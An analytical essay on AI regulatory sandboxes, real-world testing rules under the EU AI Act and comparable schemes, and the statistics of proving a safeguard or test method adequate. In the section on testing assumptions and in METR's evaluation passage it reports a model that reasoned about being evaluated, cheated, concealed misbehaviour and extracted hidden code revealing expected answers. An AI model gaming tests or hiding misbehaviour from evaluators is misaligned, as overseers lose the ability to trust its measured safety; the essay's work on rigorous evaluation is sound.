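Article 60 of the AI Act sets the terms on which a firm can test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions without entering a sandbox. It originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The Commission then proposed to include AI in products that have their own EU safety legislation, such as toys and lifts. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of the extended framework.

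Article 60 covers some safeguards but not others. Annex III lists one safeguard, software that watches students for signs of cheating in an exam, as high-risk. The bank's phone-camera check is also a safeguard, but Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The bank therefore doesn't need to notify anyone under Article 60, but the article doesn't give it any permission either.

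Suppose a company wants to test its cheating detector at a university. It first writes a real-world testing plan, which describes the test's aims, method, location, subjects and duration, and how the company will monitor it. The company submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act against products on the market, in the country where the test will happen. A company that wants to test in three countries must go to the authority in each.

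The authority then has 30 days to answer. If it approves the test and the plan, the company can go ahead once it has met the other conditions. If it doesn't answer, both count as approved, except in countries whose national law does not provide for tacit approval, where the company still needs express authorisation. Article 60 doesn't specify whether a request for more information counts as an answer, so to avoid approving a test by accident, an authority should refuse an incomplete plan and invite the company to resubmit it.

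The company must also register the test in an EU database, with a summary of the plan. The public can't see the entry unless the company agrees. Tests for law enforcement and migration go into a separate secure section, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. A company from outside the EU needs a legal representative in the Union. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. For example, if the detector wrongly flags a student, the university must be able to ignore the result.

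The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The article doesn't require the authority to approve the extension. A test could therefore begin without a reply from the authority and run for a year without anyone there having read the plan. The authority can still inspect the test without warning, and if it notices that the company has broken the conditions, it can suspend or end the test.

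The students must consent before they take part. Under Article 61, the company has to tell them the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, any inconvenience it may cause, their right to refuse or leave, how to have a decision reversed, and the test's registration number and a contact. It must date and document their consent and give them a copy. Students may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and may ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but withdrawal doesn't affect what the company has already done. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case the test must not harm the people concerned, and their data must be deleted afterwards.

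These are decent protections for the students, but they make it harder to find out whether the detector works. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 students would cheat, and that only ten of those 50 agree to take part, while almost all the other students do. One more miss would then change the measured miss rate by ten percentage points. Students whom the software has flagged also have good reason to withdraw and demand deletion, which could remove the most informative cases. The company can reduce the loss from withdrawals by recording anonymous totals as it goes. To make up for the cheats who don't take part, it will probably have to pay volunteers to cheat, though that measures how well the software catches people who have been told to cheat.

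### Provisional approval for cars

EU vehicle law deals differently with an authority that is slow or unsure. A new car model needs type-approval, an official finding that the type meets the technical rules. One national authority grants it, and the others must normally accept it. Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 covers technology that is incompatible with those rules, perhaps because they were written for drivers who keep their hands on the wheel.

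The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility, describe the effects on safety and the environment, and provide test results showing at least an equivalent level of protection. This is the ordinary equivalence requirement, with the evidence due before approval. The trial is of a vehicle or one of its systems, but in practice the authority also has to judge a test method, because the prescribed test may not fit the new technology and the manufacturer then has to propose another.

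The Commission makes the final decision after consulting a committee of member states. Until it decides, the national authority may grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own territory. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states without delay and send them the file. The other member states may accept the approval for their own roads, but only in writing. If the Commission authorises the exemption, the approval is valid for at least 36 months, and the Commission may limit the number of vehicles. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months after the decision. Vehicles built under it before then can still be sold in the countries that had accepted it.

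Tesla has used this route for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. It applied to the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, under existing international rules for driver assistance and, for functions those rules did not allow, under Article 39. The RDW appears to have approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026. Under Article 39, Dutch drivers could then use the system, but every other country could wait before allowing it.

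Article 39 gives the Commission no deadline, so a decision can take years. The delay inconveniences the manufacturer, but it also keeps an unproven technology on the roads of the country that vouched for it. People there may object, especially since pedestrians can't opt out of the trial.

### Waivers in the United States

Texas and Utah each run an AI sandbox that can lift state rules. The Texas sandbox took effect on 1 January 2026 under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. A firm applies to the state's Department of Information Resources and needs approval from the department and any agency whose rules would be waived. The application must describe the AI system and its intended use, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how the firm would deal with harm, and show that the firm complies with federal AI law. A test may last up to 36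 months, and the department can extend it for good cause. The state may not punish a participant for breaking a waived rule, but the state cannot waive the Act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI systems designed to encourage self-harm.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates an agreement with each participant after consulting the agencies concerned. An agreement can last up to 12 months, and the office may extend it once by another 12. Neither state appears to set a deadline for a decision or to treat silence as approval. Both schemes are for AI systems, so a firm could test a safeguard in either if the safeguard was an AI system and a state rule hindered it.

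The proposed federal scheme would be much more generous to applicants. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed it. Under the bill, a firm would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal regulations waived or modified. The office would forward the application to each agency responsible for any of those regulations, and the agency would have 90 days to decide. An agency that missed the deadline would be treated as having no objection. If an agency refused, the firm could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

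| Scheme | Who is told | Decision period | Effect of silence | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI sandbox (Article 58) | National authority running the sandbox; data protection authority if the project uses personal data | Three months | No admission | None fixed; must suit the project |
| EU real-world testing (Article 60) | Market surveillance authority in each country of testing | 30 days | Approval, unless national law has no tacit approval | Six months, plus six on notification |
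| EU vehicle approval (Article 39) | One national authority, which informs the Commission and other member states | None fixed | Provisional approval continues in the home country and in countries that accepted it | None while the Commission decides; ends six months after a refusal |
| Texas | Department of Information Resources and affected agencies | None found | No waiver | 36 months, extendable |
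| Utah | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which consults affected agencies | None found | No agreement | 12 months, plus 12 |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | White House science office and affected agencies | 90 days per agency | Agency counts as not objecting | Two years, renewable up to ten |

### When silence means yes

The case for tacit approval is that it gives officials a reason to answer by the deadline. Delay costs the authority almost nothing, but a start-up with ten employees has to pay them while it waits, and may run out of money before the authority decides. Officials also have a reason to delay, because they can expect a scandal if they approve a bad trial, whereas few people hear about a good trial that never took place.

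When a regulator's silence counts as approval, the number of unexamined trials can grow quickly. Suppose an authority receives 120 testing plans a year and has the staff to examine 80. If it must expressly approve each one, 120 plans are waiting after three years, and a new applicant will wait 18 months. If 30 days of silence counts as approval, nobody waits longer than that, but 40 unexamined tests start every year. The risk depends on which 40 they are. An authority that sorts plans on arrival and examines the most dangerous first may miss few serious risks. If it examines them in order of arrival, it could review a tool for sorting job applications and miss one that decides who gets emergency care.

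The shortage of staff is real. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official name of the Omnibus, cites the delay in setting up national governance as one reason for amending the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned in April that some authorities might receive more resources than others. If a country has not yet designated its market surveillance authority, a company has nowhere to submit a plan, so the 30 days cannot begin. The dangerous period comes just after designation, when the authority can receive plans but has very few staff.

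Tacit approval may not help applicants much. An overstretched authority can protect itself by refusing every plan on the 29th day, forcing firms to start again. The rule works best where the authority must give reasons for a refusal and the firm can challenge it. Even then, a firm with tacit approval has nothing in writing from the authority about its plan, which could be a problem if a test goes wrong and a court asks whether the firm took reasonable care.

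Whether a regulator's silence should count as approval depends mainly on who gets hurt if the trial goes badly. Under Article 60, the people in the test have normally consented, they can leave, and someone can reverse what the system decided about them. With those protections and a six-month limit, tacit approval is reasonable for most AI systems, although the authority should have to approve the extension explicitly. Tacit approval is also reasonable for a new safeguard that runs alongside the approved one, since the approved one still catches what the new one misses.

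Notifying the regulator and giving it a chance to object is not enough when a new safeguard replaces the approved one. If the bank's new identity check lets a forger through, the victim is the person whose name is on the account, who never agreed to the test and may not find out for months. A new test method that replaces the approved one endangers the users of every system it wrongly passes. In both cases the regulator should have to give explicit approval. The SANDBOX Act is weakest here, because an agency's silence could clear the way for a two-year waiver of a safety rule. The White House office would still handle the application, but it has a small staff and is poorly placed to judge whether a new check on medical software is as good as the old one.

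Legislators who allow tacit approval could easily show its effects by requiring each authority to publish how many tests began without an answer from it. As things stand, the public part of the EU database will not show this number. If it rose from three to 40, a parliament would at least know that its regulator needed more staff.

### Choosing the authority

The European Parliamentary Research Service warned that providers might deliberately choose less stringent AI sandboxes, and that enforcement of the Act would become inconsistent. Article 58 increases the incentive to do this by requiring member states to recognise participation in one another's sandboxes and give it the same legal effects. A firm that received little scrutiny in one country therefore leaves with the same status as a firm that another country examined closely.

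The implementing regulation is meant to make the choice matter less. All authorities should apply common criteria and the templates adopted by the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member state representatives. Under the draft, they only had to take the templates into account. The final recitals say they should use them and may depart from them only where strictly necessary. This will make the paperwork more alike, but it won't ensure that officials ask difficult questions. The Council's December 2026 recommendation on sandboxes in general is also limited. It encourages cross-border schemes in which authorities agree how to share responsibility, as The Brussels Times reported, but it isn't binding. Divissenko regards even the non-binding approach as a useful way to build a common culture from the bottom up, and shared habits among supervisors may well reduce the differences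 between authorities more than templates do.

Firms may choose an authority for reasons other than leniency. A medical start-up, for example, may prefer one that knows about hospitals or whose officials speak its language. Firms have had little choice so far, with only one national AI sandbox operating in May 2026, and nobody has shown that any of them picked it for its leniency. The worry that firms will seek out lenient authorities is a prediction about what will happen once there are 20 or more sandboxes.

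The problem is less serious for real-world testing, because the company must go to the authority of the country where it tests. It can still pick the country, and one where silence counts as approval is obviously attractive. But the authority there is responsible for its own residents and must answer to them if something goes wrong. The weak point is communication between countries. An authority that stops a test must inform its counterparts in other countries where the company has tested the same system, but Article 60 doesn't require a company to tell one authority that another has already turned down its plan. Asking about earlier refusals on the form would fix that.

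Article 39 deals with the problem best. Carmakers have long been able to choose where they seek type-approval, and the diesel emissions scandal of 2015 showed how little some authorities had checked. Under Article 39, an authority that approves something too readily puts only its own country's roads at risk at first, and it has to send its evidence to all the others. The same arrangement would suit a new safeguard or test method for AI. A country could accept it provisionally for use at home, send the file to the rest, and let each decide whether the evidence was good enough to follow. A chatbot is harder to confine to one country than a car, but the legal effect of a test result is no harder to confine, since other countries could decline to accept the certificate.

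## How a trial shows that a new method is good enough

An authority relying on someone else's trial needs to know how bad a method could be and still have produced the same results. A report that a new identity check stopped every forgery is weak evidence if the bank tried only ten forgeries, and not much stronger if it tried 300 copies of the same one. The calculation is simple, but AI tests often violate its assumptions.

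### What to measure

A trial has to measure the share of harmful cases that the new method misses. If 10,000 people apply for an account and 20 of them are forgers, software that accepts everybody is right 99.8% of the time but misses every forger.

The false alarm rate is the share of honest cases that the method stops. At 1%, the bank turns away about 100 honest customers to catch at most 20 forgers. Most automated checks have an adjustable threshold, and a stricter setting lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate. The sandbox plan should therefore fix the setting in advance and require both rates at that setting, so that a firm can't quote its miss rate from a strict setting and its false alarm rate from a lenient one.

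In a trial of a test method, each AI system is one case. A miss is an unsafe chatbot that passes, and a false alarm is a safe one that fails. A laboratory can ask one chatbot 3,000 questions in an afternoon, but the results still count as only one case when judging the method.

Repeatability means that the same method gives the same result on the same case. Chatbots word their answers differently each time, so a chatbot may pass a test once and fail it the next time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. In his worked example, where answers are right or wrong and the questions range evenly from easy to hard, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds. Only new questions reduce the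 rest, so repeating a short test cannot make it precise.

A method should also give the same result in a different laboratory. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the evaluators first reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, to confirm that their own set-up worked. They also documented their hardware, because it can affect the results. A regulator could ask two laboratories to do the same with any new test method.

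Cost affects safety as well as budgets. A test method that costs a tenth as much as the approved one can test every chatbot update instead of one in ten on the same budget, which may be worth a slightly higher miss rate. The cost should include the staff who handle false alarms.

### Three comparisons

A trial can compare a new method's results with those of the approved method on the same cases, with known correct answers, or with expert judgement. Medical regulators have long had the same choice, because a blood test also gives a yes-or-no answer about something nobody can see directly. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers such tests. In its notice of the guidance, the FDA mentions comparisons with another device, with a recognised reference method or "gold standard", and with clinical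 criteria for diagnosis.

Comparing a new method with the approved one can mislead, even though it is the obvious choice when the law asks for equivalence. For example, a bank might unknowingly have 100 forgers among its applicants. The employee who checks applicants under the approved method misses ten of them, and the new software misses five, including four that the employee also missed. If the bank treats the employee's verdicts as correct, the software appears to have missed one forger and raised six false alarms, when those six are forgers that it caught and the employee missed.

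The bank might then send the cases on which the two disagreed to a forensic laboratory. The laboratory would correctly find that the software was right about six forgers and wrong about one, but it would never receive the cases of the four forgers whom both had missed. The bank would conclude that there were 96 forgers and that the software missed 1% of them, when it really missed 5%. Statisticians call this procedure discrepant resolution. In a 2003 draft, the FDA warned that it is inadequate on its own if the existing standard is imperfect, according to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*.

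The comparison still gives the correct difference between the two methods. The software missed five fewer forgers than the employee did, and the laboratory's figures (one against six) show the same gap. So comparing a new method with the approved one, and resolving the disagreements, can show which is better and by how many cases, but it cannot show how good either is. It can establish equivalence, but a regulator who also wants a minimum standard needs cases with known answers.

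Testers usually get these cases by planting them. The bank can commission forged passports, and a laboratory can take a safe chatbot and build faults into copies of it, such as recommending wrong doses only when the user writes in Polish. The laboratory then mixes the faulty copies with untouched ones and checks which ones the new test method flags as faulty. Planted cases include only the kinds of faults that testers thought of, so the miss rate on real cases may be higher.

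Sometimes a trial has neither an approved method nor a known truth to compare the new method with. For example, whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed teenager is harmful is a matter of judgement. The best available reference is a panel of experts who rate the replies independently, without seeing the new method's ratings. The trial should also report how often the experts agree with each other. If two panels of psychologists agree on 85% of replies, a method that agrees with the first panel on 85% matches it as well as the second panel does. A trial that uses the first panel's ratings as its reference could not show that the method is better than the psychologists, even if it is.

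### Running the old and new methods side by side

In a side-by-side trial, the bank's employee still makes the decisions, while the software checks the same customers and records results that nobody acts on. No customer is worse off if the software misses a third of the forgeries.

The employee must not see the software's result first, because people tend to defer to a machine and the two would agree too often. The trial must also run both methods on every case. If the employee screens applicants first and passes on only those who look genuine, the trial will test the software only on forgeries that the employee missed.

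The bank can get some protection from the new method during the trial by refusing anyone whom either method flags. As long as the employee stays as careful as before, protection cannot fall below what the approved method offers. In the example above, four forgers would get through instead of ten. If the two methods' mistakes were unrelated, fewer than one forger on average would fool both, but a very good forgery tends to fool both people and software. Using both methods also causes more false alarms. If each wrongly stops 1% of honest customers, the two together may stop nearly 2%.

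To learn something about how forgers behave when only the software stands in their way, the bank can let the software open the account immediately and have the employee check the customer within a day. No money can leave the account until the employee has done so. A forger then has to fool only the software to open an account, but the bank still relies on the employee to stop the theft. If the law requires the employee's check before the account opens, the regulator would have to lift that rule or grant a provisional approval.

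When the new method is a test, the regulator keeps issuing certificates based on the approved test and runs the new one on the same chatbots. Failing the new test is a reason to examine a chatbot more closely, but passing it does not yet count toward a certificate.

### How much a clean record proves

When a method stops every attack in a trial, its true miss rate may still be above zero. Call the miss rate p, and assume that every attack has the same chance p of getting through, whatever happened to the others. The chance that n attacks in a row all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

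(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a method misses nothing in 300 attempts, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%, because a method with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of missing nothing. To support a miss rate below 0.1%, a trial needs 3,000 attempts without a miss.

Drug regulators rely on this "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that finding no harm doesn't prove there is none. The bound also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the people who score an AI trial notice only 80% of the attacks that succeed, 300 attempts with no recorded success support a bound of 1.25% rather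 than 1%.

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applies the rule. The researchers planned for 1,250 patients on a painkiller, so that if none had liver trouble they could put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000. Since some patients develop liver trouble whatever they take, the researchers expected a few cases and added a control group of similar size. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, because a trial with a few misses is hard to judge unless the approved method faced similar attacks.

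*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a general version for other confidence levels, which a regulator who wants more certainty can use. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the bound for 300 attempts without a miss rises to about 1.5%. Misses also raise the bound. At 95% confidence, one miss in 300 attempts gives a bound of about 1.6%, and two give about 2.1%.

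Requiring a perfect record would reject many good methods. A safeguard with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the level that the trial is supposed to guarantee, has a 22% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a miss. A larger trial that allows a few misses is fairer to the firm and gives the regulator more information.

### When 300 attempts count as 77

The rule of three requires independent attempts, and attacks on AI systems are rarely independent. A tester typically thinks of ten types of attack, such as a printed mask or a replayed video, and makes 30 versions of each. If one replayed video fools the software, others probably will too. The within-type correlation measures how much versions of the same type of attack tend to succeed or fail together, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (all 30 have the same result).

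With equal groups of m attempts and correlation r, the effective number of independent attempts is

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With ten types of 30 attempts each and a correlation of 0.1 within each type, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 300 attempts then count as about 77 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.9%.

| 300 clean attempts | Within-type correlation | Effective number | 95% upper bound |
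|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 types of 3 | 0.1 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 10 types of 30 | 0.1 | 77 | 3.9% |
| 10 types of 30 | 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 10 types of 30 | 1 | 10 | 26% |

(The last two rows use the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for such small numbers.)

Adding new types of attack therefore helps much more than adding versions of the same type. Miller gives a general formula for groups of any size and applies it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The margin of error was three times as large as the simple formula gave, so those questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

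A trial in which every attack fails can't be used to estimate the correlation, because the results are all the same and Miller's formula gives an error of zero. The regulator has to take the correlation from earlier trials in which some attacks succeeded, or assume a cautious value. This choice can affect the bound more than anything else in the calculation. Raising the assumed correlation from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the bound in the table from 3.9% to 14%.

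### Showing that the new method is no worse

Most approved methods miss something, so it is usually fair to require only that a new method not miss noticeably more. A trial that finds no statistically significant difference doesn't establish this. Suppose an employee misses six of 300 forgeries and the new software misses nine of another 300. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 percentage points in the software's favour to 3.5 points against it, so the software might be far worse.

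A non-inferiority trial deals with this by setting a margin in advance, the largest increase in the miss rate that the regulator will tolerate. The software passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. If p is the new method's true miss rate, q the approved method's, and d the margin, the number of attempts needed for each method is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ [d − (p − q)]²

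The 1.96 means that a method worse by the full margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, the chance of passing a method that really has the miss rate p, at 80%. If both miss rates are 2% and the margin is one percentage point, the trial needs 7.84 × 0.0392 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,070 attempts for each method.

A margin of half a point would require four times as many attempts, about 12,300. If the software is better than the employee, with a true miss rate of 1.5%, about 1,200 attempts are enough for the one-point margin. If it is slightly worse, at 2.5%, the trial needs about 13,800 attempts to show that it is still within that margin. A firm with a clearly better method can therefore run a much smaller trial than a firm with a marginal one.

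A trial needs fewer attacks if it uses the same ones on both methods. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because the same cases tend to be hard for both systems, and taking the difference on each case removes that shared difficulty. If the correlation between the two methods' misses is 0.5, the trial needs about 1,540 attacks, each tried on both methods, instead of two separate sets of 3,070. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations of language models, can calculate the sample size needed to detect a difference between two models, with an option to simulate this kind of correlation.

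Because a trial needs so many attacks, it can't simply wait for real ones. If one application in 500 is a forgery, a bank needs about 1.5 million applications to see 3,070 forgeries. The problem is worse for a test method, since no regulator will find thousands of unsafe chatbots. If a method catches all 40 unsafe chatbots in a trial, the upper bound on its miss rate is still about 7%. A laboratory can plant faults in many copies of the same chatbot, but the copies are related, so the correction for grouped attempts applies here too.

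The formula doesn't help to choose the margin. A margin of one percentage point allows misses to rise from 2% to 3%, an increase of half. Legal language tends to leave the margin open. In Germany, video identification must meet security standards "comparable" to those of an in-person check, according to a leaflet from the city administration of Mainz (Landeshauptstadt Mainz, 2025), and the later draft ordinance would compare automated checks with video calls. If each comparison allows a loss of one point, automated checks can be two points worse than in-person checks, although nobody approved a loss that large. Setting a maximum miss rate as well as a margin prevents this.

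### Where AI testing breaks the assumptions

The formulas assume that the attacks in a trial are a random sample of the attacks that the method will face. Miller explicitly treats test questions as draws from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. But a tester cannot sample future attacks. A regulator cannot learn from ten types of attack how the method will handle an eleventh that nobody thought of, however many versions of each the tester makes.

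Attackers also choose which attacks to use, so a safeguard can fail more often in use than its miss rate suggests. If it misses 1% of attacks that arrive at random, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. He can then repeat whatever worked and sell it to others, so within a week most attacks may be of the kind that succeeds. Testing a new safeguard only with old attacks also makes it look better than it is, because attackers designed them to beat something else. A fair trial lets testers adapt their attacks to the new safeguard and report how long they took to get past it.

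A further assumption is that the trial happens once, but developers usually run the test, fix what failed and run it again. If a firm submits 20 versions of a safeguard, each too weak by the full margin, and tests each on fresh attacks, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The authority should therefore ask for the results of every run, not just the last, and set a stricter threshold when there have been many runs. *evalci* applies such a correction across all pairs of models, so that a user can't report only the flattering comparisons.

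The system may also behave differently because it is being tested. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was still easy to see, and said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. No number of clean attempts can rule this out, because the bound applies only to behaviour under test conditions. METR thinks that finding out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

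The formulas hold only while the threats and the method stay the same as in the trial, but AI developers change their models every few weeks.

### When the test itself is wrong

So far we have assumed that the answer key is correct. In 2026, audits of three prominent AI tests found serious errors in all three. These tests measure capability rather than safety, but developers use such measurements in safety decisions. OpenAI, for example, tracks coding ability as part of its framework for deciding which models are too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

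SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software by running hidden tests on the repaired code. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older problems and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed, and that 59.4% of these problems had material flaws. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention, so correct repairs that used another name failed.

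OpenAI also found that all the leading models it checked could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problem descriptions, which shows that they had seen them in training. This made the models look stronger than they were, whereas the flawed tests made them look weaker, and the two errors may not cancel out.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, models that pass 80% must be passing some broken ones. One likely reason is that some hidden tests accept incomplete repairs. Another is that models copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test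 is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI's audit is a good example of running two methods side by side. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the whole test. Five engineers also reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and they put the number at 249, or 34.1%. The engineers were more than twice as likely to name lax tests as the main fault. A company that had used only the agents would have missed many of the tasks that let bad repairs through.

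But neither method was applied to the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. As with the four forgers, the remedy is to examine a random sample of what everyone accepted. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the entire set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two figures also include tasks whose main fault was lax tests, which don't make a task unsolvable. Without those tasks, the figures fall to about 23% and 25%, so the results of the two audits are closer than they seem.

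More worryingly, the earlier audit would have found few tests that accept bad work. OpenAI examined problems that a model often failed, where tests were likely to be too strict, but models pass tests that accept bad work. Starting with failures is reasonable for a coding benchmark, but an authority that audits a safety test should start with the passes, because a test does the most harm when it wrongly clears a dangerous system.

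The third case, in which the known truth was wrong, is FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it issued a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Epoch AI announced the suspected errors before it had finished checking them, and it kept the old version available. Regulators should expect the owner of an approved test method to do at least the same.

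A test with sound questions can still give very different results if nobody has settled how to score it. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

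METR's standard rule counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval, from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

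If a regulator had set a limit at 50 hours, the outcome would have depended on the scoring rule. A sandbox plan should therefore say how to score cheating, refusals and crashes before anyone has seen the results. This stops a firm from choosing the rule that suits it, but doesn't ensure that the rule is right. METR had a rule and still considered none of the three numbers robust. Because the measurement had failed, it relied on expert judgement, concluding from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

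Those other scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. A regulator can make the evaluator's right to publish a condition of the trial.

### The Luxembourg procedure and its software

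The AI Act tells authorities to run sandboxes but not how to run a technical test in one. Researchers in Luxembourg have proposed a procedure. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, divide a sandbox project into 29 activities, from the first call to a helpdesk to monitoring after the exit report. The authority inspects the provider's controls, such as its risk management and documentation, and technical experts test the system. The testing has six stages, which follow a method from RISE, a Swedish research institute:

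1. The provider and the experts decide what to examine, such as a medical chatbot's resistance to manipulation.
2. The experts choose suitable types of test.
3. They link each type to a standard, a published method or accepted practice, and pick the tools.
4. They set up the test environment with its data and records, or guide the provider in doing so.
5. They or the provider run the tests.
6. They and the provider write up the results for review with the authority.

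This is a sensible order of work for testing an AI system, but it takes the test methods as given. The third stage relies on standards and published research to justify them, which is a lot to trust after the audits of 2026. An authority trying a new test method would have to add planted faults, a margin and a sample size. Nobody has yet shown that the full procedure works, since the two projects that Buscemi and colleagues use to illustrate it, an emotion-recognition start-up and a maker of street cameras, are hypothetical.

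*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes software that part of the same team has since built for such assessments. A user fills in a questionnaire about the AI system, and a language model turns the answers into a standard profile. The user then picks tests from a catalogue. The software stores the results in a common format, presents them differently to lawyers, engineers and officials, and generates reports. The common format is the most useful part, because the output of different testing tools is hard to compare and authorities are meant to learn from one another's sandboxes under the AI Act.

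The developers have confirmed that the format can hold the output of ten testing tools for language models and conventional machine learning. They also used the format, the display and the report generator in a pilot with a real start-up, and the report became an appendix to the official exit report. The testers ran the tests separately and imported the results, so the pilot did not cover the software's own test engine. It also did not cover the questionnaire or the tamper-evident log. The language model sometimes assigned a system to the wrong sector or left out groups of people it affects, and the developers have not measured how often this happens.

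The pilot therefore shows that the software can record and present test results, but it doesn't show that the tests are good. To enter the catalogue, a tool must work with the software, produce output in the common format and come with documentation, but its miss rate doesn't have to be known. Buscemi and colleagues leave open whether a public authority should one day confirm that a test measures what the law requires.

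A provider that influences the choice of tests has a conflict of interest, because it can make its system look good by leaving out tests the system would fail, without misreporting anything. The software lists the selected tests in the report, so the authority can see what is missing and may insist on a minimum set. For a trial of a new safeguard or test method, the authority should go further and have an independent laboratory choose the cases, with some kept secret until the final run.

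## What trials of AI testing and safeguards have found

Regulators have so far learned more from trials about why AI systems are hard to test than about how well any particular test or safeguard works. Most trials tested a product. Only one of the trials described below produced enough published figures for an outsider to estimate a safeguard's miss rate.

### Singapore's pilot

In Singapore, outside firms rather than developers test each AI application, which removes one conflict of interest. In February 2025 the country's digital-sector regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, and released the findings on 29 May. About half of the 33 organisations were based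 in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States.

The testers examined whole applications, such as a customer service chatbot with its company documents, not just the language model. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven only in beta or with selected users, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Twelve served a company's own staff, and 12 had a person check the output as part of the normal workflow.

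Although the pilot officially tested AI products, its organisers mainly wanted to learn about test methods. They asked how each deployer saw its risks and how the tester designed the tests, but did not ask to see the results. The pilot therefore gives a good picture of how professionals test AI applications, but can't show which of their methods work.

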